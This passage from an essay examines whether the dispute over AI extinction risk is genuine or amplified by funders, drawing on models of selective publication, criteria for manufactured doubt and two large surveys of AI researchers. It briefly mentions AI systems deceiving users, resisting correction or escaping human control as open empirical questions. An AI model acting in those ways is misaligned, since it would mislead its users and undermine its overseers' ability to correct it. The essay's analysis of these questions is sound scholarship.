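One objection to this model is that the company knows from the start how each scientist's method will perform, which no real sponsor could know. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) instead modeled a company that learns from experience which of 100 scientists to keep funding. They had expected the effect to weaken, but the company could still block agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. Adding a second funder who chose scientists at random partly counteracted the company's influence.

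The research a sponsor selects can also be entirely correct. Besides studies of genes and stress, the tobacco companies supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. They could use this finding to draw attention away from cigarettes.

### Does the model apply to extinction risk?

The model of selective sharing depends on scientists being able to test B as often as they like. It also depends on the modelers knowing that B is better, which is how they know which messenger is the propagandist. In the AI dispute, nobody can run repeated trials of superintelligence to see how often it causes extinction, and nobody knows which side is right. The model can therefore show how someone might amplify doubt or fear about AI, but not who is doing so. An interested party has no trial results to choose from, so it has to select arguments, forecasts and eminent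 people to quote.

Forecasts are the most similar to trial results because they vary, and a campaigner can choose among them. Suppose 1,000 researchers give estimates of extinction risk from zero to 50 percent. One campaigner quotes the 50 highest and another quotes the 50 lowest, and every quotation is accurate. Collecting more data works well in the model but helps much less here. Asking more researchers gives a better picture of what researchers think, but it doesn't make them right, because they may all share the same mistaken assumption.

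Eminent scientists' names are probably the easiest thing to misuse. Weatherall and colleagues note that in the historical cases, the most effective propagandists were often prestigious scientists from other fields, like the physicist Frederick Seitz. AI research is a large field, so even a view that only 5 percent of researchers hold will have some distinguished defenders. It is useful for policymakers to know that Hinton is concerned and LeCun is not, but they can't infer from either man's view how many of his colleagues agree with him.

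Policymakers can examine an argument directly, but they can't tell from a misleading study itself that it is one of the 26 that mislead by chance. A critic can point out the flaw in a bad argument, and a good argument stays good no matter who pays to circulate it. Circulating arguments selectively still does harm if the policymaker never hears the critic.

Industrial selection may apply to AI better than selective sharing does, since it needs only a sponsor and a variety of methods. Researchers study extinction risk with theory, forecasts, historical analogies and experiments on current systems, and they disagree about which to trust. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have taken money from big technology companies or worked for them, so companies have had plenty of opportunity to choose which researchers to support.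 That doesn't show that they selected for skepticism, and a donor could select for concern in the same way. Any resulting bias would be harder to correct than in research on heart drugs, because no trial can count the deaths in time.

Some questions in the dispute do allow repeated trials, such as how often current AI systems deceive their users or resist correction, and for these the danger of selective publication is much closer to the one in the model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that technology companies can test their products privately and decide afterward what to publish. Most of its examples come from social media. Meta's researchers used a lenient standard of statistical significance when they reported that Facebook improved well-being, but Meta's studies with academics on the 2020 election used a stricter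 one. A 2.6 percent fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under the stricter standard but would have been under the lenient one. Each standard is defensible, but using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms makes a product look safer than it is.

### The same methods can amplify fear

These mechanisms work whether the message is reassuring or alarming. In the worked example, a propagandist who wanted to promote B could pass on only the 50 studies with more than five successes. Policymakers would then think B works 68 percent of the time, when the true rate is 55 percent. They would be right that B is better but would greatly overestimate its advantage. Someone could exaggerate extinction risk in the same way, even if the risk is real.

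News coverage may mislead policymakers even without a sponsor. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) models journalists who report accurately but cover only events far from what the public considers normal. Suppose hurricane seasons are on average half a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) worse than people think normal, and journalists cover only seasons at least one standard deviation from normal in either direction. The average season in the news is then about 1.1 standard deviations worse than normal, more than double the true figure. Critics have complained of this kind of distortion in coverage of mad cow disease and bird flu.

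Balanced reporting can help by pulling an exaggerated average back toward what people consider normal. But when Mohseni and colleagues combined balance with a preference for extreme events, readers greatly overestimated how much events vary. An article that pairs Christiano's 50-50 estimate with LeCun's complete lack of worry could have this effect, because it omits everyone between these two ends of the range of opinion.

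## What separates a genuine dispute from a manufactured one?

Honest research can mislead people, and sincere researchers can be useful to a sponsor, so money or selective publicity around a dispute doesn't show that someone manufactured it. Philosophers and sociologists of science have looked for criteria that identify manufactured disputes. Most had tobacco, climate change or AIDS in mind, where independent scientists had already established the main facts. Most of the criteria depend on having such facts, and nobody has established them for extinction risk.

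### Why motives and money are not enough

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the fourth report of the UN's climate panel. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, think something is wrong with this offer but find it surprisingly hard to say what. The institute wanted a particular answer, but so do most scientists when they run an experiment. It also had political and economic motives, but selfish motives can help science, since researchers who want credit for a discovery spread out over more approaches. People who care only about money or politics would probably harm science. But some climate skeptics seem to believe what they say, and an outsider can rarely prove that someone has no interest in the truth.

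Either side of a dispute can also accuse the other of having a financial motive. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the medical consensus exists to enrich drug companies. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* quotes a book that accuses Anthony Fauci, for decades a leading US government scientist, of turning public fear into billions in profits for drug makers. Drug companies do profit from HIV treatment, so a rule to distrust whichever side has money behind it would have steered patients away from drugs that kept them alive.

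### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner base their own account on inductive risk, the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Richard Rudner, a scientist should demand stronger evidence before declaring that a drug has no serious side effects than an inspector needs before passing a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug would do more damage. Evidence is never complete, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and that decision depends partly on values.

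In their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms science if all of the following are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The dissenting research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

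A producer risk is the harm to an industry if scientists wrongly call its product dangerous, and a public risk is the harm to everyone else if they wrongly call it safe. Research on bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics, shows how the conditions work together. In one review, 90 percent of government-funded studies linked low doses to harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen, although bisphenol A is suspected of causing harm because it resembles estrogen. Using these rats made the studies less likely to raise a false alarm but much more likely to miss a real danger.

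Every experiment trades these two errors against each other, so that alone doesn't make a study biased. According to Biddle and Leuschner, these studies are biased because they broke a US expert panel's rule that toxicologists should choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing.

Severe consequences belong in an account of harm to knowledge because hypotheses that carry them attract powerful opponents, who can keep a bad argument alive. A poor argument against Einstein's theory of relativity would not last, since no industry would promote it. But after two critics attacked the climate scientist Michael Mann's "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, a congressman sent him a letter demanding his funding sources, his computer code and an account of his work for the UN climate panel. The National Academy of Sciences later supported the graph's main findings, but by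 then Mann had lost research time and needed lawyers.

### The objections from HIV and vaccines

*The Fight Against Doubt*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, argues that no proposed criterion reliably separates good dissent from bad. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their case against Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. Denying that HIV causes AIDS and denying that childhood vaccines are safe are both clear examples of harmful dissent, but they hurt the drug companies that sell the treatments and vaccines rather than protecting an industry. Producers' interests conflict even in the climate dispute, because accepting the science costs oil companies money and helps alternative energy companies. Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, so these cases don't strictly refute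 them, but an account that misses AIDS denial would be of little use in health policy.

The objection to the second condition matters more for AI. Both sides may accept a rule but disagree about whether anyone broke it. Biddle and Leuschner say that Mann's critics threw out a real pattern in the data as noise, but many disputes are about which patterns are noise. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, had already rejected two older criteria, that legitimate dissenters respond to criticism and that they share some standards with the people they criticize.

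Bisphenol A may be a less clear case than it looks. Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* counts it among the hard cases because some commentators blame the chemical industry for the dissent, while others think the dissenting view deserves a hearing.

### Miller's replacement conditions

Miller keeps the reasoning behind the four conditions but stops relying on producers. He considers dissent inappropriate if the process that generated it or brought it into policy is politically illegitimate (for example, because of massive lobbying), if accepting it would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or if it relies on standards of evidence outside a workable range.

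The workable range is easiest to see in statistics. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong at most 5 percent of the time. Miller thinks 4.6 or 6 percent would have served as well, but 45 percent would not, because results barely better than chance would pass. A workable standard also can't rule out an unwelcome result in advance. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn genetically modified to contain a toxin, and almost all of them died within eight days. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

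One objection to the fairness condition is that an unfair distribution of risk doesn't make a claim false. Miller replies that value judgments enter into scientific claims during research, so flawed values produce flawed claims. That inference seems hasty. An oil company acts unjustly if it leaves poor countries to bear the risk that it is wrong, but we can't infer from that injustice how much the planet will warm.

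Fairness is also hard to judge when the two sides predict different harms. AIDS deniers claimed that the drugs caused the symptoms, so they considered treatment the unfair risk, and South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki adopted their view as policy. Miller would use the predictions of whichever side is more likely to have knowledge. Experts might agree because agreeing serves some other purpose, because they were lucky or because something misled them all. If these explanations look implausible, knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. Miller looks for experts who mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, for evidence from a variety of methods, and for agreement across groups such as public and private employers or liberals and conservatives. He thinks the consensus on HIV passes, and he attributes the dissent to a few scientists' personal investment in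 their own theory and to the political support they found.

Both sides can also fail this test for knowledge. Miller argues that the astronomers of Copernicus's time didn't know that the Sun goes around the Earth, since the Church kept people from exploring other views. Copernicus didn't know that the Earth goes around the Sun either, because he couldn't explain why the Earth seems to stand still. The part he got right was a lucky speculation.

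### Criteria that don't require judging the science

*Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (Le Bihan and Amadi, 2016) argues that harmful dissent requires only that someone produces skewed science and someone spreads it effectively to the public. Outside agendas and severe consequences can contribute, but are neither necessary nor sufficient. This account fits amplified doubt better than the four conditions do, because it treats publicity as part of the problem and doesn't depend on which industry gains.

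Skewed science is still difficult for an outsider to recognize. Sociologists have suggested looking at who is arguing and how. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, Weinel (2008) imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and starting a national scare with a press release. He thinks policymakers could safely ignore the claim after asking four questions. Does the claim try to fit in with existing science? Does the person who started the controversy have relevant expertise? Has that person done any research or similar work to support the claim? Are experts still arguing about it?

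Martini and Andreoletti (2021), in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, offer six criteria that also rely mostly on the social structure of science, and apply them to the controversy over statins, which lower cholesterol. In a blog post on pseudoscience, Martini says a non-expert can make similar checks by asking whether a claim comes from inside the relevant scientific community and whether it went through peer review. He treats failing a check as a red flag rather than proof.

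The dispute over extinction risk is genuine by Weinel's questions. Hinton and LeCun both helped create the field, researchers on both sides have published work, and they are still arguing. Peer review doesn't separate the sides well, since both make much of their case in essays, interviews and posts on X. But these questions can only identify a controversy with almost no real disagreement in it. A real disagreement would count as genuine even if publicity made a 5 percent minority look like half the field. Weinel recognizes this problem and says policymakers should first ask whether the disagreement they see in public matches the uncertainty among experts.

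### Applying the conditions to AI

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can be applied to skepticism about the hypothesis that advanced AI poses a substantial extinction risk. Wrongly rejecting that hypothesis could lead to human extinction. Doubt about it also helps companies avoid expensive rules, so a critic can argue that skepticism protects producers while endangering the public. But producers and the public share more of the risk than they did with tobacco. A cigarette executive could avoid smoking, whereas an AI that killed everyone would kill the executives and shareholders too. Those executives and shareholders differ from the public mainly in how much they gain if nothing goes wrong.

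The case against the skeptics is weakest on whether they violated conventional standards. Toxicologists had a rule about choosing rats, but AI researchers have no comparable rule for estimating the danger of a machine that nobody has built. Even if LeCun is wrong that better design would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, he has not broken a rule of that kind.

A critic of those who worry about extinction can start from the opposite hypothesis, that the risk is negligible. If governments wrongly rejected that hypothesis, the public might wait longer for new medicines, or a few large companies might gain lasting control of the technology. These harms would be severe, though smaller than extinction. Whether the conditions about producers are met then depends on whether money amplifies concern. If the largest laboratories want rules that would keep out their competitors, concern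 protects those laboratories and harms small developers and the public. Otherwise, concern mostly threatens producers. As with the skeptics, the condition about standards doesn't help, because giving a probability of extinction without a date or method is poor practice but doesn't violate any established convention.

Both exercises had to start by assuming a settled hypothesis for the other side to dispute. The Surgeon General's report provided one for smoking, but AI has no equivalent, so whoever chooses the hypothesis decides which side has to defend itself. The 2023 statement shows that many eminent people want extinction risk treated as a priority, but it isn't a scientific finding, and the skeptics don't have a finding of their own either.

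Miller's fairness condition has the same problem here as with AIDS denial. People worried about extinction say that ignoring the risk would endanger eight billion people who never agreed to it. Skeptics say that acting on a false alarm would hurt patients who need new treatments and distract governments from people whom AI is already harming. Each side is probably right about who would suffer if the other is wrong. Asking which side has knowledge doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute looks more like astronomy in Copernicus's time than like HIV. Researchers use "extinction risk" for different events, start from different assumptions, and rely heavily on forecasts and analogies that other researchers reject.

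The rule against ruling out a result in advance is one part of Miller's account that does apply here, and an outsider can spot violations without knowing who is right about the risk. A skeptic who accepts only an actual takeover as evidence has set a standard that nobody can meet in time to prevent one. A concerned researcher who treats an AI's bad behavior as proof of danger, and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something, makes the same mistake in the other direction.

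Elliott suggests treating hard cases as disputes over value judgments, including how much weight to give a piece of evidence. His main example is the treatment of lingering symptoms after Lyme disease. Prominent physicians called the case for long courses of antibiotics "antiscientific", and most experts read the randomized trials as showing no benefit. But some trials found temporary improvements in fatigue, and some patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, which may have made them less likely to benefit. Reasonable people can weigh these facts differently, much as LeCun and Amodei did with the July attack.

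Wrongly calling a dispute manufactured also does harm. Elliott discusses "manufactured consensus", a term for claiming that scientists agree when reasonable opposing views remain. Some commentators think journalists made this mistake about the origins of COVID, possibly because critics had scolded them for giving climate skeptics too much space. Calling AI skeptics merchants of doubt without evidence that anyone has amplified their view would risk the same error, as would calling people worried about extinction a doomer industry.

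### Five observable tests

The historian Gerald Markowitz argues in *Flavors of Uncertainty* that journalists should investigate whether a controversy is legitimate or created, instead of only showing both sides. They can partly investigate this for AI without first deciding how dangerous the technology is. The table lists five questions they could ask, with the answers to expect if the dispute is genuine and if it is manufactured.

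| Question | Genuine dispute | Money amplifies doubt | Money amplifies concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do private records contradict public claims? | Private and public views mostly match on both sides | Companies dismiss the risk publicly but may take it seriously in private | Companies or donors warn publicly but may discount the risk in private |
| Do opinions differ by employer or funder? | Only slightly, among researchers with similar specialties and information | Researchers paid by companies that oppose regulation are more skeptical | Researchers paid by worried donors or laboratories are more concerned |
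| Did money precede belief? | Beliefs form and change independently of funding | Companies fund existing skeptics (selection), or researchers turn skeptical after funding (influence) | Donors or laboratories fund the already concerned (selection), or researchers grow concerned after funding (influence) |
| Does attention exceed a view's share among researchers? | Attention roughly matches each view's share | Skeptics get more than their share | The concerned get more than their share |
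| Do positions move with evidence? | Both sides revise their views when relevant evidence arrives | Sponsored skeptics change their arguments but keep their conclusion | Sponsored warnings continue even after reassuring evidence |

Private records did the most to expose the tobacco companies, but they can mislead in both directions. A company can amplify a view that its executives sincerely hold, so finding no contradiction between its private and public statements doesn't clear it. A contradiction may also mean little, because people in a large company disagree, and a leaker who looks for long enough can find an embarrassing message that had no effect on company policy. The absence of such messages is also weak evidence while the files remain closed, as the tobacco companies' files did for decades.

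Differences of opinion between researchers with different employers are easier to measure but harder to interpret. The gap that Barnes and Bero found among reviewers of passive smoking was damning partly because the science was already settled. An equally large gap among AI researchers would show that employment and opinion are linked, but not which group is mistaken. It could come from selection, influence or inside knowledge, as with the senior staff at Anthropic. Finding no gap could also mislead, because if most academic computer scientists have received money from large technology companies, there may be too few independent researchers for a fair comparison.

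Checking whether researchers received funding before they formed their views can help show whether the money influenced them or funders selected them for what they already believed, but it can't rule out amplification. Morganroth held his views on heart drugs before companies funded him, and the funding still helped make his method the standard. Researchers may also change their views in the hope of a later grant, which would make influence look like selection. The opposite mistake, seeing influence where there is none, is easy to make with AI. An impressive new system can attract investors and alarm researchers in the same month, so someone who gets a grant that month and then becomes more worried may be responding to the system rather than the money.

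The closest measure of amplification is a comparison between a view's share of media attention and its share among researchers. Suppose 20 percent of researchers hold a view, but 50 percent of the experts quoted in the news hold it. News coverage then makes the view look two and a half times as common as it is. The share among researchers is hard to measure because it depends on who counts as a researcher and how a survey words its questions. Petersen and colleagues' study of climate coverage also shows the danger of choosing one side's representatives from a list of people who are already prominent. A view can get too much attention without a sponsor, since reporters like famous names and extreme forecasts. To blame a sponsor, a critic would have to trace the publicity to someone who paid for it.

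The tobacco industry clearly failed the test of changing its position with the evidence, since Philip Morris planned to prolong the controversy over secondhand smoke even after leading scientific authorities had found the smoke harmful. But honest people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that advanced AI will escape human control at 50 percent, and another puts it at 1 percent. Both then see an incident that is twice as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 67 percent and the second to about 2 percent. The second researcher looks stubborn but has given the incident the same weight as the first.

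A more informative test is to ask researchers for their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their overall view, before the answers are known. If a researcher names a crux and then explains away the answer, observers have reason to be suspicious. The test works only if someone can answer the question before a superintelligence exists.

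## What do AI researchers believe when they are surveyed?

Judging whether doubt or fear gets more attention than it deserves requires knowing how common each is among AI researchers. Two large survey programs have tried to find out, and their best-known results look incompatible. In one, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 percent, while in the other, only about 3 percent named existential risk (extinction and similar catastrophes) as their biggest worry about AI.

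### The two surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its main question. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only the next 100 years, and the third covered only catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the broadest version gave a median of 5 percent and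 a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

The median for the version about losing control was 10 percent, higher than the median for the general version. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave an outcome this bad at least a 10 percent chance.

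AI Impacts published its 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72 percent wanted more priority for AI safety research. Concern may not have risen after 2023. About half of respondents that year had already given 10 percent or more to one of the three versions of the main question, all of which mention extinction and disempowerment.

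The other survey comes from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, a team there emailed 99,516 researchers with papers in the AI sections of a public archive. This population was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey's best-known question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words.

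The UCL team then sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and lost jobs (7.1 percent). Hype about AI was named by 5.1 percent of respondents, alignment and control by 4.0 percent, and existential risk by 3.4 percent (about 126 people).

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
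|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 analyzed |
| Responses as a share of invitations | About 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| What the main question asked for | Probability of extinction or similar | One greatest worry |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |

### Why both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5 percent chance of someday ending humanity. This researcher would answer "5 percent" to AI Impacts but might well answer "misinformation" to UCL, because misinformation is already happening and seems easier to do something about. If every AI researcher thought this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent and UCL would report that no researcher worried most about extinction.

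People can also hold a startling belief without worrying much about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an AI safety event that October, describes researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". It also suggests that academics might avoid naming extinction because, after the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, they came to prefer rigorous present results to predictions. Since 77 percent of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organizations, this preference may have led them to emphasize current harms.

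Researchers can also expect AI to be good on balance and still see a substantial chance of disaster. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists that classified 41 percent as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone in that group could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still be enthusiastic about AI in hospitals.

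Neither survey directly measures how many researchers think extinction risk deserves priority now. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3 percent of researchers "prioritise existential risks", but this reads too much into the answers. A researcher who worries most about misinformation can still want governments to treat extinction as a priority. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* called for "a global priority", which doesn't have to be the top one. AI Impacts' 72 percent figure is about prioritising safety research, which includes a lot of work that has little to do with extinction, such as making current systems more reliable.

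The 3.4 percent also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. A member of the team acknowledged in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that sorting answers by hand involved subjective judgment. The team had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, and disempowerment. Together these come to 12.0 percent, which would put them ahead of malicious use. This total overstates concern about extinction, because some answers may have been counted twice and others were about something milder. But at least the 1 percent who feared disempowerment described something AI Impacts' question explicitly covers.

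A skeptic can also combine categories. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which all concern what people do with AI. Extinction was not the main worry of most respondents in 2024, however one groups the answers.

Any test for amplification depends heavily on which survey it uses. Suppose half the experts in news stories about AI are worried about extinction. If "worried" means giving it at least a 10 percent chance, as 38 to 51 percent of AI Impacts' respondents did in 2023, the coverage roughly matches expert opinion. If it means naming existential risk as one's greatest worry, the coverage exaggerates the share of worried experts almost fifteenfold. The share of researchers who want extinction risk to be a priority probably falls between these figures, because some who give it a 10 percent chance don't want to act on it, while some who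 do want action worry more about something else. A survey could narrow the range by asking the same people for a probability, their greatest worry and a list of what governments should do first.

If the respondents were at all typical, about half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or higher, which contradicts the popular claim that only a fringe is concerned. The popular claim that extinction preoccupies most researchers would also be wrong.

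### Were the respondents typical?

UCL reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed answers from 4,260 of those, or 4.3 percent of the people it invited. AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate also counts everyone who entered any answer, but 14 percent of those invited reached the last question.

A low response rate can greatly distort a survey's results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In the most extreme case, everyone who ignored AI Impacts' 2023 invitation would have answered zero, and only about 7 percent of the researchers it contacted would put the risk at 5 percent or more. Nobody has suggested anything that extreme, but one reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk and so may not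 have opened the survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so unconcerned researchers had no obvious reason to stay away. They could have quit at the questions about extinction, but 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it. Even if those who quit were the least concerned of all, the median estimate would still be 5 percent, because so many respondents gave that number.

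Some recipients might have recognized AI Impacts and guessed the subject. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long known for warning about AI. The logos made little difference to how many people replied. Grace admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

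The most convincing check is to look at respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and the median among those who answered "a little" or "very little" was also 5 percent. Only 10.3 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. People who campaign about extinction therefore can't be responsible for the median, even if they were more likely to take part.

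This check makes the survey a better measure of opinion but a worse guide to the danger. Someone who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines has little basis for saying 5 percent and may only mean "unlikely, but who knows". Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so further thought doesn't seem to remove the worry, though people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

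Respondents may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In another team's study, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that Grace knows of only one such result, and that someone who really believes in a one-in-a-million chance would be more likely to type 0 or 1 percent than 5. This is a reasonable defense of answers of 10 or 50 percent, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a tiny number, but it is less convincing for someone who types 5 because it feels small.

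The known differences between those who replied and those who didn't partly cancel out. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they rated extinction or disempowerment as more likely.

Grace thinks UCL's methods were worse. UCL didn't pay respondents and doesn't appear to have measured how they differed from nonrespondents. This criticism seems right, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection. Grace's other complaints, that UCL didn't clearly explain its choice of population and apparently excluded 20 percent of finished surveys, are weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues explain how they built their list of authors and sampled from it at random, and they analyzed only finished surveys whose respondents had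 clicked to consent.

The UCL team objects mainly to the question AI Impacts asked, rather than to its sample. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future whether or not they ask researchers. Like UCL, she finds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

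### Did the funders shape the answers?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points to AI Impacts' links to effective altruism and argues that the wording of the survey questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. Readers have some reason to check a group's work when it reports that researchers are worried about AI and depends on donors who share that worry.

AI Impacts says it has had little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of survey has been easy to find. It paid respondents about $100,000 of that money, mainly to attract people who would otherwise have ignored the survey. Grace finds it implausible that anyone would spend so much to reduce a bias while trying to create it. The payments are decent evidence against deliberate manipulation. The result among people who had thought little about the subject is better evidence, because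 critics can assess it without knowing Grace's motives.

But Grace's reply mostly addresses whether donors influence a survey, not how they choose which surveys to fund. A donor who worries about extinction can fund a team that already wants to ask about it, and people will cite the resulting number in articles and speeches for years. If the money had come from a donor worried about lost jobs, it could have paid for an equally honest survey that nobody would cite in a debate about extinction.

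The UCL team studies the sociology of technology and presents the 3 percent figure as "a corrective to the 'AI safety' focus on long-term, speculative risks". The team also concludes that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's term. That is plausible, given a list dominated by misuse and misinformation, but the survey didn't ask respondents how likely they thought superintelligence was. Each team chose a question that would make its own concerns visible, as survey teams usually do, and there is no evidence that either distorted the answers.

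### Do company researchers answer differently?

Neither program found a large gap between researchers in industry and those in universities. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5 percent in both groups. The two medians could still differ modestly, with one at 5 percent and the other at 10, but the result shows that concern was not confined to people whose employers might gain from it.

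Alexander notes that most respondents to the 2024 survey were academics, and argues from this that experts without ties to big AI companies are just as concerned as those with them. The survey does show substantial concern outside the companies. But a direct comparison would be needed to show that the two groups are equally concerned, and many of the academics may also have received money from the companies.

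In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely than university researchers to name hype (7 percent against 4) or jobs (9 percent against 7) as their greatest worry, and almost none of them named environmental damage. These differences fit the idea that companies employ people who are more relaxed about AI, though companies seem to have little reason to encourage worry about hype. O’Donovan and colleagues report no such difference for existential risk, but they might have missed a moderate one because only about 126 people named that risk and most respondents worked outside companies.

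Researchers' worries about AI seem to depend more on what they believe about its future than on who employs them. In the UCL survey, 51 percent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent compared with 10 percent). This is what one would expect from a genuine dispute about where the technology is going, but money could still play a role, because a company or donor could also affect whether researchers think AGI is coming.

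In the UCL data, respondents who believed that AGI is inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, about four in ten opposed that pace and 29 percent supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025), which covered an early release of the results.

These comparisons group all industry workers together, from engineers at small software firms to the people training the most powerful models. Employees of the leading AI companies may think differently from the rest. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The petition doesn't mention extinction or show what share of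 employees agree with it, but it suggests that at least some of the companies' staff are worried.

### Estimates from people who already care

People who choose to work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers overall. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

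That is five times AI Impacts' 2023 median, but the groups differ in more than expertise. People rarely make a career of preventing a catastrophe if they consider the risk negligible, and organizers of a meeting on existential security tend to invite people who already share their concerns. The attendees may also know more about the problem than a typical researcher, and they answered more than two years later. Some of the gap could reflect this knowledge or new evidence, but the median of such a group isn't a measure of how common its view is in the field.

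A group can give even higher estimates without knowing more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a public event at Harvard University, using a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. They were twice as pessimistic as the safety leaders and about ten times as pessimistic as AI researchers in 2023, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend an event about AI and extinction.

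A journalist could accurately report that "people who follow AI closely" put the risk at 5, 25 or 50 percent, depending on the group asked. Only the 5 percent figure comes from an attempt to survey the whole field.

### How dated are the surveys?

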